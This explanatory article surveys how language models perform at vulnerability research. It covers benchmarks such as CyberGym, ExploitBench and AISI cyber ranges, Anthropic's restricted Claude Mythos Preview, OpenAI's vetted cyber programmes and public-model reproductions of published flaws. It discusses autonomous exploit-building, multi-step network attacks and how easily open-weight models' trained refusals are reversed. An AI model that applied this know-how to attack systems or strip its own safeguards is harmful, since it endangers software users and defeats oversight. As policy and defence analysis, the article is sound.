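# What publicly available language models can do in vulnerability research, and what that means for restricting access to stronger ones

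## Vulnerability research, kinds of access to a model, and how skill is measured

Vulnerability research is the search for vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker could use to make a program do something it should not, such as reveal private files or run a stranger's commands. Software makers who want to repair vulnerabilities and criminals who want to use them to break in do much of the same work, and language models can now do a good deal of it.

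In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to a handpicked group of technology and security companies because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Within days, Stanislav Fort of AISLE, a company with its own flaw-finding system, replied in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap, publicly available models recovered much of the same analysis. Whether this weakens the case for restricting Mythos depends first on which parts of the analysis the small models recovered, because vulnerability research is a series of quite different tasks.

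### From a missing check to an exploit

A hypothetical program for a library's self-service desk reads a membership file that contains the length of the member's name, followed by the name itself. The program sets aside memory for 32 characters, then copies as many characters as the file specifies without checking that the length is 32 or less. A longer name therefore overwrites whatever is stored next to that space in memory.

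To notice this, a researcher first has to look in the right place. The copying takes up a dozen lines, and real programs are large. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,507 real vulnerabilities, and the median project in it has 1,117 files and 387,491 lines of code. The researcher has to guess which parts handle data from strangers and which of those are worth an hour's reading.

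Spotting the flaw is much easier when the right dozen lines are already on the screen. A junior programmer who knew they contained a flaw would probably see the missing check.

The next task is to tell real flaws from false positives, which are reports of a vulnerability where there is none. For example, the library program might reject long names at an earlier point, in a different file. The copying would then look wrong but be harmless, and only someone who traced the data through the program would know. This task grows as scanning gets cheaper. Fort argues that inexpensive models can make up for weaker judgement by scanning everything, but this can produce many false positives. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed, and a model catches all ten while raising a false alarm on one sound function in twenty. About 500 of its 510 reports would be wrong. In Fort's follow-up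 test, most of the models that caught a flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system, also reported one in the corrected code.

How much a real flaw matters depends on facts outside those dozen lines, such as whether a stranger can supply a membership file or only a librarian can, and whether the desk ever runs this part of the program. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* gives several reasons why a real vulnerability may have no practical effect: the code may not run in the configuration people have installed, an attacker's input may never reach it, or the flaw may not combine with others into anything useful.

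The fix here is one line. Fixes tend to be small (the median in CyberGym changes seven lines in one file), but programmers still get them wrong. The library program might make the same mistake when it copies the member's address, and a programmer who fixes only the code that copies the name would leave that second flaw in place. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, audited CyberGym and found 178 cases in which the supposedly fixed program kept part of the flaw. In 89 of them, the new check was too weak. In the rest, the programmers had missed a duplicate of the faulty code or a neighbouring branch of it.

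An exploit is a working program or input that takes advantage of a vulnerability. An over-long name will most likely just crash the library desk's program, and an input that does so is called a "proof of concept" because it proves that the flaw exists. An attacker usually wants more than a crash. They need to control what the program does next, despite the defences that operating systems and browsers have against this kind of error. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic stress in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026) that a proof of concept does not show that an attacker could cause harm. The researchers were most worried by Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an exploit and join them into a complete attack.

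Success at one job is weak evidence of success at the next. Spotting is mostly recognition, weeding out false positives requires a readiness to conclude that nothing is wrong, and building an exploit is engineering in which every part has to work. A test can also do one of the jobs for the model. Fort's experiments isolated the faulty function first, and Fort wrote plainly that they did not show open models finding and weaponising the flaw on their own. In the LessWrong forum thread *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Fort called them "toy experiments", separate from AISLE's record of finding new flaws in real software. A critic replied that Fort's article had nonetheless used them as evidence that small models could find the same flaws as Mythos Preview. The critic added that the models had received snippets of code with hints. Anthropic's chief worry was exploits and Fort's main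 evidence was about spotting, so the two sides were partly talking about different jobs. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* noted that the reproductions did not rule out an advantage for Mythos Preview in building exploits.

### Who can use a model, and on what terms

The other half of the dispute is over what "public" means. There are four kinds of access to a model, and the developer keeps a different amount of control in each.

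| Access | Who can use the model | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | Anyone; they can download its parameters (the numbers it learned in training), run it and modify it | Nothing, for copies already downloaded |
| Closed and public | Anyone with an account on the developer's service or an authorised one | Filters, monitoring, account bans, withdrawal |
| Vetted access | Organisations or people whom the developer approves | The same, plus the choice of users |
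| Unreleased | The developer's own staff and any testers it invites | Everything |

Mythos Preview belonged in the third row, although people usually speak of it as withheld. Vetted access can also apply to a less restricted version of a model that the public already has. OpenAI runs a programme named Trusted Access for Cyber, and Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program, which Cheng and colleagues describe as a way to block suspicious use more aggressively without cutting off people who are defending their own systems. Nor does a model have to stay in its row. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights in November, as AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes. (AISI is the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.)

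Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with misuse. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, distinguishes system-level from model-level safeguards in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). System-level safeguards, such as filters on requests and answers, user monitoring and account bans, operate around the model on the developer's servers. They work only while every request passes through a supervised service. A company that hosts an open-weight model can add its own filters, but users can switch to another host or run the model themselves.

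Trained refusals, by contrast, are part of the model and come with the download. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that anyone who has the weights can often reverse them easily. CAISI warns that users who host a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist clever prompting. Refusals also have gaps before anyone tampers with them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-development tasks, which defenders have legitimate reasons to set.

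If a developer keeps attack material out of the training data, the model still lacks that practice after its weights are published, though anyone who downloads it may train it further. A developer who finds a weakness in a closed model's safeguards can quickly repair it or withdraw the model, but AISI considers both options permanently lost once the weights are published.

People often confuse "open-weight" with "publicly available". A publicly available model is any model that the general public can use, including closed ones. Fort's summary calls the models "open-weights", but the eight that detected the FreeBSD flaw include Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a closed model from Google. Later in the article, Fort writes more carefully that some of the models were open. The "publicly deployed" group in *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) also includes both kinds, with five closed models from Anthropic,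 OpenAI and Google and three open-weight models from China. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a closed model, was the only one in that group to complete an exploit.

Whether a public model is closed or open-weight matters for decisions about restrictions. These decisions are usually based on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. If a closed public model matches a withheld one, its developer can still tighten the filters or switch it off, so the match is at least as good a reason to restrict the public model as to release the withheld one. If an open-weight model matches the withheld one, nobody can withdraw the open-weight model, so continuing to withhold the other protects very little.

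CAISI turned off the system-level safeguards of the closed models before measuring their capabilities, and AISI does the same in some of its tests. Scores from these tests therefore measure what a closed model can do, which may be much more than the public can get it to do. For an open-weight model, there is almost no difference between the two.

### Capture-the-flag tasks

The oldest kind of test comes from security competitions. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, the model has to retrieve a piece of text, the flag, hidden in a deliberately insecure system. AISI's narrow tasks are of this general type and cover vulnerability research, cryptography and reverse engineering of compiled programs. AISI uses 70 of them for comparisons over time. The easiest 18 suit a technical person with little security background, and the hardest 8 normally require more than ten years in the field. CAISI's CTF-Archive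 has 285 hard challenges from a platform that Arizona State University developed.

CTFs are easy to mark and repeat. But the player knows that a solution exists, because somebody put it there. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also points out that even expert-level CTFs test skills in isolation. CTFs are also becoming too easy to measure the strongest models. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI researchers said in spring 2026 that the newest models were beginning to exceed the limits of AISI's tests.

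### CyberGym

CyberGym uses real, known vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects rather than invented puzzles. They come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs random input until something breaks. The model has to write an input that crashes the flawed version of the program but not the corrected one. There are four levels of help, starting at level 0, where the model sees only the flawed code. Level 1 adds a short description of the flaw, level 2 adds a record of where the program crashed, and level 3 adds the fix. The main score is for level 1.

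That description usually names the type of flaw, its cause and roughly where it is, so the model can skip most of the search. When Wang and colleagues withheld it from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, the share of flaws the model reproduced fell from about 9 per cent to 3.5 per cent. CyberGym also covers only memory errors, mostly in programs written in C and C++, and tests only whether the model can trigger a crash. It doesn't score judging severity, writing a fix or building an exploit, and it doesn't penalise false positives.

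CyberGym argues that a model's score at reproducing known flaws is a reliable proxy for its skill in the real world. When two models were run on 431 current projects without descriptions of any flaws, GPT-5 found 22 zero-days (vulnerabilities for which no fix has been published) and GPT-4.1 found 7. GPT-5 was also the better of the two at reproducing known flaws, but two models are thin support for a general claim. The paper also shows how few crashes lead to new discoveries. In the main test, 759 of the models' inputs crashed the corrected programs as well. Only 35 of those still crashed the latest versions, and the researchers traced these to nine new flaws after removing duplicates.

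Ding and Wu's audit suggests that a model can pass a task without triggering the intended flaw. By their count, 338 of the 1,507 tasks (22.4 per cent) have materials that disagree with one another. In 110 of these, the description and the fix both point to a different flaw from the one behind the reference crash. They also examined a full run by GLM-5.3, a later Z.ai model. It passed 85.3 per cent of the tasks, but 89 of those passes came from triggering some other flaw that the newer version of the program also fixed. Requiring proof of the right flaw lowered the figure to 78.8 per cent. In another 20 cases, the model triggered the right flaw but failed because the newer version crashed too. A language model made most of these judgements, and nobody has independently checked the ones about individual passes, so the exact numbers may shift. Still, a gap of a few points between two strong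 models on CyberGym could easily be noise.

A successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), covers more stages of vulnerability research. For each of 920 vulnerabilities from 139 projects, the model has to find the flaw, trigger it and write the fix. The benchmark does not test whether the model can write a full exploit.

### ExploitBench

ExploitBench starts roughly where CyberGym stops. Lee and Brumley took 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs the code of web pages in Google's Chrome browser. For each one the model receives the flawed version, a short description and the fix, and then tries to get as far as it can towards a full exploit. The benchmark records progress as 16 capability flags in five tiers, numbered downwards:

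- Tier 5: the model's input makes V8 run the code that the fix changed.
- Tier 4: the input makes the flawed version misbehave, often by crashing, where the corrected version does not.
- Tier 3: the model gains some control over memory inside V8's sandbox, an area walled off so that a flaw in the engine does not endanger the rest of the browser.
- Tier 2: that control extends outside the sandbox.
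- Tier 1: the model takes over what the program does next, and at the very top runs code of its own choosing.

Automatic checks award the flags and use fresh random values each time, so a model cannot pass by claiming success or copying a number from an earlier attempt. Chrome's V8 defences stay switched on.

The model is given the fix from the start, so tier 5 tests little more than reading comprehension, and the benchmark does not measure the ability to find unknown flaws. It most closely matches the position of an attacker during the patch gap, the time between the publication of a fix and its arrival on users' machines. Lee and Brumley also leave out weaponisation (turning a demonstration into something an attacker could deploy) and reliability on machines that differ from the test machine. Even the top flag represents control of roughly one browser tab. Their main figures take the best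 of three attempts, so they show peak rather than typical performance.

The gap between two models also depends on which measure is used. CAISI reports the percentage of flags a model collects, and GPT-5.5 collected about 41 per cent to Mythos Preview's 57. But a model can collect flags on the lower tiers without producing anything an attacker could use. Lee and Brumley's main test, which has a somewhat different set-up, also counts finished exploits, of which GPT-5.5 produced none and Mythos Preview 18.

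Scores also depend on the harness, the software around a model that gives it files, tools, repeated attempts and checks on its output. When Lee and Brumley's harness added encouragement along the way, GPT-5.5 reached tier 3 on 22 flaws instead of 13, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues), a larger benchmark from the same period, covers 898 vulnerabilities in V8, the Linux kernel and many other programs. It defines exploitation as turning a vulnerability into a concrete security impact, and it gives credit only for a complete exploit, not for intermediate steps. Its standard setting has some security defences switched off. As with CyberGym, a model can also succeed through a flaw other than the intended one. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview's total was 157 if only the intended flaw counted and 226 if any route did.

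### Cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which a model tries to carry out a whole attack. The best known of AISI's ranges, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI thinks it would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tests models on this range and on a second one, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Besides doing vulnerability research, the model has to plan, remember what it has learned and move from machine to machine. When it gets stuck, AISI cannot always tell whether it lacked security skill or lost track of what it was doing. In that study, results kept improving as the model was given more computing power. Each time the computing power was multiplied by the same factor, results improved by about the same amount,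 and the researchers saw no plateau.

In the early ranges, the model started with access to the network, faced no defenders, and was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. Newer ranges add some of the missing defenses. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) pits the attacking model against AI defenders. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) includes honeypots, which are decoys that expose an intruder, and the models it tested were often fooled by them. AISI's hardest range has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, according to its report *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

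Irregular argues that pointing a model at real software and counting the flaws it finds is not a benchmark. The result depends on the choice of system, the timing, the operator and luck, and once somebody discloses a flaw, no other model can discover it afresh. Anthropic's first evidence of Mythos Preview's skill nevertheless came from such a search. Cheng and colleagues write that when Anthropic announced the model, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure it, so the company had it search for zero-days and build exploits for the ones it found.

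## Claude Mythos Preview: a model withheld from the public

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 50 organisations would get access to Claude Mythos Preview and that it had no plans to offer the model to the public. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published the same day, gave the technical details. It reported that the model had found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser. It also reported that Anthropic engineers with no security training had asked the model one evening to find a serious flaw and had a working exploit by morning.

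Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic did not explicitly train it for vulnerability research. Carlini and colleagues attribute its skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision. If they are right, any company that builds a good enough programming model will probably produce one with similar skill, even without intending to.

### How the search worked and what it cost

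The researchers gave the model a program and its source code on a machine cut off from the internet and asked it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, identified possible flaws and ran the program to check them. Many copies worked on different files, and a final run of the model filtered out wrong or trivial reports. The model found almost all the vulnerabilities without human help after the initial request.

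Most of the flaws in the post are memory errors, like the over-long name in the library program. Standard tools reliably catch these errors when they happen, so the model could check its own guesses. The researchers had found no false positives in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. This method removes much of the false-positive problem for memory errors, but not for flaws such as a login page that admits the wrong person, which cause no crash for the tools to detect.

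Searching the operating system OpenBSD for flaws took about 1,000 runs and cost under $20,000. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this number "only makes sense with full hindsight". Nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so finding that flaw meant paying for the failed runs too. The search also produced several dozen lesser findings. If that means about 40, the average cost was around $500 each.

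The FFmpeg search took several hundred runs and cost roughly $10,000. Separately, the model started from published flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, and built one of its harder exploits in under a day for less than $2,000. These figures appear to cover only the cost of running the model and exclude pay for the people who set up the work and checked the results.

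### What outsiders can check

Anyone can inspect the handful of flaws that Anthropic described after the software's maintainers had fixed them. One in OpenBSD was 27 years old and let a stranger crash a machine over the network. Another, in FFmpeg, was 16 years old, and automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting it. In FreeBSD, the model found a flaw that let a stranger take complete control of a file server, and it wrote the exploit. It also combined several Linux kernel flaws to give an ordinary user full control of the machine.

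These are hard-to-find flaws in heavily tested software, but Anthropic chose which ones to show. They are not all dangerous. Carlini and colleagues say the FFmpeg flaw is not critical and would be difficult to exploit. Once the details were public, other researchers could give the same code to other models, which led to the reproductions.

Carlini and colleagues used a benchmark to compare Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model that the public could use. Each model tried to write exploits for flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox. Mythos Preview produced a working exploit 181 times, while Opus 4.6 had done so twice in several hundred attempts. The target was a stand-in for Firefox that lacked the browser's sandbox and other outer defences, and Mozilla had already fixed the flaws.

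Almost all of the 181 successes relied on the same two flaws, according to Anthropic's system card (the document that reports the model's test results), as quoted in flyingpenguin's critical blog post *The Boy That Cried Mythos*. Without those flaws, the success rate fell from 72.4 per cent to 4.4 per cent. The post concludes that Mythos Preview was then indistinguishable from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a public model. That may be fair for this test, but Mythos Preview was far ahead of the public models in Lee and Brumley's ExploitBench, where the browser engine's defences stayed on.

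Anthropic's own benchmark supports the same conclusion. The company runs each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points to open-source programs and grades the worst crash on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached the third level once, but no higher. Mythos Preview reached the fifth level, full control of the program, on ten targets.

In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit-building. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 per cent interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. It also found that some of the disagreement about the two models arose because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was very close to GPT-5.5, whereas Anthropic's partners received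 a stronger one.

The public has little but Anthropic's word for everything else. By 7 April, maintainers had fixed less than 1 per cent of the vulnerabilities, so Anthropic withheld the details of the rest. It estimated that these included thousands of high- or critical-severity flaws, partly because outside experts had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of them. But Anthropic sent its most severe findings for review first, so the 198 were probably not a random sample.

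A larger check gave weaker results. In an update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported on 1,752 open-source findings that the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers confirmed that 90.6 per cent were real vulnerabilities but only 62.4 per cent deserved that rating, which still leaves 1,094 serious flaws.

Anthropic also published hashes (digital fingerprints) of documents that describe some of the undisclosed flaws. Once Anthropic releases a document, anyone can check it against its hash to confirm that the company had the document in April. Until then, readers can't tell from the hash what the document contains, and Carlini and colleagues concede that the files could be empty.

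### AISI's test

AISI ran its own tests of the model and published the results in April. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The model could use up to 50 million tokens per run (a token is usually a word or part of one).

AISI also ran Mythos Preview ten times on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview finished the attack three times, which no model had done before, and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Results were still improving at the token limit. Because the network had no active defenders, AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it was inside.

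The model did not finish Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network it had to get through before reaching the industrial equipment, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with such equipment.

AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released to the public in late April, finished The Last Ones three times, as often as the first version of Mythos Preview. With ten attempts each, the difference between six and three could easily be luck. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of a gap, because no other model had finished that test.

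### The argument for a head start

Anthropic never proposed to keep this level of skill from the public for good. Its argument was about who should have it first.

Anthropic claimed in its April announcement that models can now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It argued that, given the pace of progress, similar skill would soon spread, possibly to developers not committed to releasing it safely. The same skill is also useful for repairing software, so Anthropic wanted the organisations behind the most important software to use the model before attackers had anything like it.

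Carlini and colleagues support this with the history of fuzzers, tools that feed programs random input. When fuzzers first came into wide use, people feared they would help attackers find flaws. They did, but they also became a standard part of defence. The researchers expect language models to favour defenders in the long run too, because developers will be able to fix flaws before new code ships. They worry that before then, attackers could gain more than defenders if AI companies release their models carelessly.

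They also advise defenders without access to Mythos Preview to start with public models such as Opus 4.6, conceding that these were already "extremely competent at finding vulnerabilities", though much weaker at building exploits. The case for withholding Mythos Preview therefore never depended on public models being bad at finding flaws, which matters for the later dispute about small models.

Anthropic's other reason for withholding the model was a lack of adequate safeguards. In May, it wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model, and that it would offer models of this class to the public once it had them. The following month, it predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027, counting from 2 June.

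### Who got access

The launch partners were Apple, Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase, three big cloud providers (Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services), the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

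At first, the partners' agreements with Anthropic kept their findings confidential, partly because the partners feared that attackers would target them. But a flaw in one company's software may well exist in another's. By 19 May, according to The Star's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026), Anthropic was letting partners share findings with other companies, governments, open-source maintainers and the public, subject to the usual rules of responsible disclosure.

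The June expansion added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Even so, Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and people would eventually need such tools.

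In August, Anthropic tried letting business customers use Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, to scan their own code. According to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), customers would receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes but could not instruct the model directly, so they could not ask it for an exploit.

Since October, Anthropic has run three tiers of vetted access under its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Individuals can apply only for the lowest, Defense Access. The other two, Red Team Access (a red team tests a system by attacking it) and Specialized Access, are for organisations. Specialized Access includes the existing Glasswing members, and Anthropic reviews each new applicant for it in depth with the US government. Anthropic considers what applicants do, whom they do it for and how well they protect their own systems,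 and it can withdraw access later.

The price has fallen too. Once the credits ran out, Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted organisations can now use that later model at prices starting at $8 and $40 respectively.

Approval is very valuable to a security company if its competitors don't have it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a new centre of power, with AI companies helping to decide which defenders get the best tools.

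### OpenAI's programmes for vetted defenders

In April, by contrast, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 tuned for defensive work, and opened it to thousands of developers, according to Neowin's *OpenAI doubles down on cyber defense*.

In May OpenAI launched Daybreak, a wider programme for defenders. CyberScoop describes three levels of access: ordinary GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber, and GPT-5.5-Cyber. The middle level refuses approved defenders less often when, for example, they analyse malicious software or check a fix. GPT-5.5-Cyber was for more specialised work, such as authorised attacks on a client's systems. In *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), OpenAI said it had trained the first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. Vetted users therefore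 got a version of a public model that refused less, whereas Glasswing partners got a stronger model.

The difference narrowed on 22 June, when OpenAI released the full GPT-5.5-Cyber to approved defenders. *Daybreak* (2026) reports that the model scored 39.5 per cent on ExploitGym, compared with 25.95 per cent for ordinary GPT-5.5, and 85.6 per cent on CyberGym, compared with 81.8 per cent. OpenAI ran these tests itself and may have used a different set-up from the one used for Mythos Preview, so the results do not show which company's model was better.

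OpenAI wrote in the same announcement that defensive capabilities "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few". It let security companies build GPT-5.5 into their products and had reached access agreements with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and EU institutions. But it still decided who could use the most permissive model.

On 10 August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI had introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Days earlier, OpenAI had delayed its next model, Astra, because it reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. According to *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* (Jungco, 2026), GPT-5.6-Cyber can test whether a flaw is exploitable and link several flaws into one attack, and defenders can get it only through a restricted tier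 named Daybreak Red. A second tier, Daybreak Blue, gives defenders OpenAI's general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for their work. According to The Hacker News (2026), the flaws found include three critical ones in a popular database and more than 400 in an operating system kernel that could give an attacker greater privileges.

### From findings to fixes

By 22 May, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their software, according to Anthropic. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the web's infrastructure, had found about 400 of them, along with some 1,600 lesser bugs. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox. But Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 the partners had confirmed or fixed in total, and outsiders cannot count them because most of the software is the partners' own.

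Anthropic's separate scan of open-source software is easier to follow because the company publishes a running count (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a May post to a security mailing list, copies part of the first version of that count. The figures cover flaws of every severity, and the November figures include flaws found by other Claude models.

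| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates, before any human review | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a known fix doubled from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number without one tripled. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009 as real. That total is somewhat high because, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside check and may contain false positives. A flaw counts as fixed once its maintainers have produced a patch, even if users have not installed it.

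In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier objected to the May figures, complaining that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic expected people to trust it while withholding the details. He also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws.

Anthropic had offered three explanations for the low number of fixes: most reports were recent, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many maintainers were overwhelmed. Some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. By November, the May reports were all more than five months old, so the first explanation no longer applied to them. Even if all 629 fixes were for May reports, about 60 per cent of those reports would still have had no known fix, leaving aside any duplicates. This suggests that maintainers were indeed overwhelmed.

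It is unclear whether the flood of findings came from a better model. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 large organisations made public and found 142 per cent more in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262 per cent more in May. But Project Glasswing also sharply increased spending, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the AI tools the project had already used. Epoch AI concluded that the model's practical advantage in finding flaws probably lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better.

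Fixes come much faster when organisations scan their own code. Anthropic reported in May that business customers had used Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers are known to have fixed through Anthropic's programme by November. Many of those maintainers are volunteers, and they have to handle reports from outsiders.

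### When the details become public

Carlini and colleagues promised to release the documents they had fingerprinted no later than "90 plus 45 days" after reporting each flaw. Maintainers get 90 days to produce a fix, after which Anthropic may publish the details without one. If a fix comes sooner, Anthropic waits about 45 days so users can install it. A fix on the last day would delay publication until day 135, so a flaw reported on 7 April could have stayed secret until 20 August. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, points out that the policy also allows 14-day extensions and broader exceptions, so 135 days is not a firm limit.

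The deadline period starts only when Anthropic reports the flaw. As of the November figures, more than 28,000 candidate flaws had neither gone through outside review nor been reported to a maintainer, so no deadline applied to them. Many may be duplicates or mistakes.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the 90-day deadline for flaws reported from 1 January 2027. Maintainers will normally have 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 for the rest. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days. Anthropic will generally wait 30 days after a fix before publishing full technical details.

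## Reproducing the published Mythos flaws with public models

In April 2026, three security companies gave public models code containing some of the flaws Anthropic had published, and reached conflicting conclusions. Fort wrote that small, cheap models recovered much of Mythos Preview's analysis. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* concluded that larger public models "can already achieve much the same results". Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reported that five public models failed to find two of the flaws unless given very revealing hints.

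The companies used some of the same models and two of the same flaws. Their tests differed mainly in how much code they gave a model and how much they told it.

### What each company gave the models

Fort gave the models the least code and the most help. Eight models, most of them open-weight, received only the function that contained the flaw. For the FreeBSD flaw, Fort also told them that the function handled network data and that a particular length value came from the sender. For the OpenBSD flaw, Fort hinted in the question at the kind of arithmetic that goes wrong. The models answered in a single step without tools, so they could not open another file or run the program.

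Vidoc Security tested two closed public models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on five of Anthropic's published examples, with three attempts each. Vidoc Security chose the file, the model split it into pieces, and separate runs examined each piece and could also look at the project's other files. The published instructions for the FreeBSD test name a range of lines. Vidoc Security explains that this range came from the model's own plan, which divided the file into 42 pieces, and was not a hint from the testers.

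Semgrep gave five models a whole file and asked them to find vulnerabilities. Three of the models were closed (Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro), and Semgrep classed the other two as open-source (DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus). It ran each model eight times on the FreeBSD flaw and eight times on the OpenBSD flaw, then repeated all the runs with only the vulnerable function.

Mythos Preview also focused on one file per run, so a file-level test reasonably imitates a single run. But in the three April tests, someone who already knew the answer picked the file or function. Carlini and colleagues did not know which file to choose, and Mythos Preview went through hundreds of FreeBSD files before it produced its result. It could also run the program to check a suspected flaw.

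All three companies sell security products, and each reached a conclusion that suits its business. Fort argues that the lasting advantage lies in the system around the model, which is what AISLE builds. Vidoc Security ends its article by promoting its product. Semgrep, which makes a code scanner, recommends using conventional tools to choose the code that a language model examines. Readers can at least check some of the work, because Fort published full transcripts, Semgrep published a score for nearly every run, and Vidoc Security published excerpts and one complete log.

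### The FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws

The FreeBSD flaw resembles the one in the library program. FreeBSD's code copies data from the network into a space of fixed size without checking that it fits. Carlini and colleagues call the flaw relatively straightforward to explain. All eight models that Fort tested found it. The smallest was GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI that cost $0.11 per million tokens.

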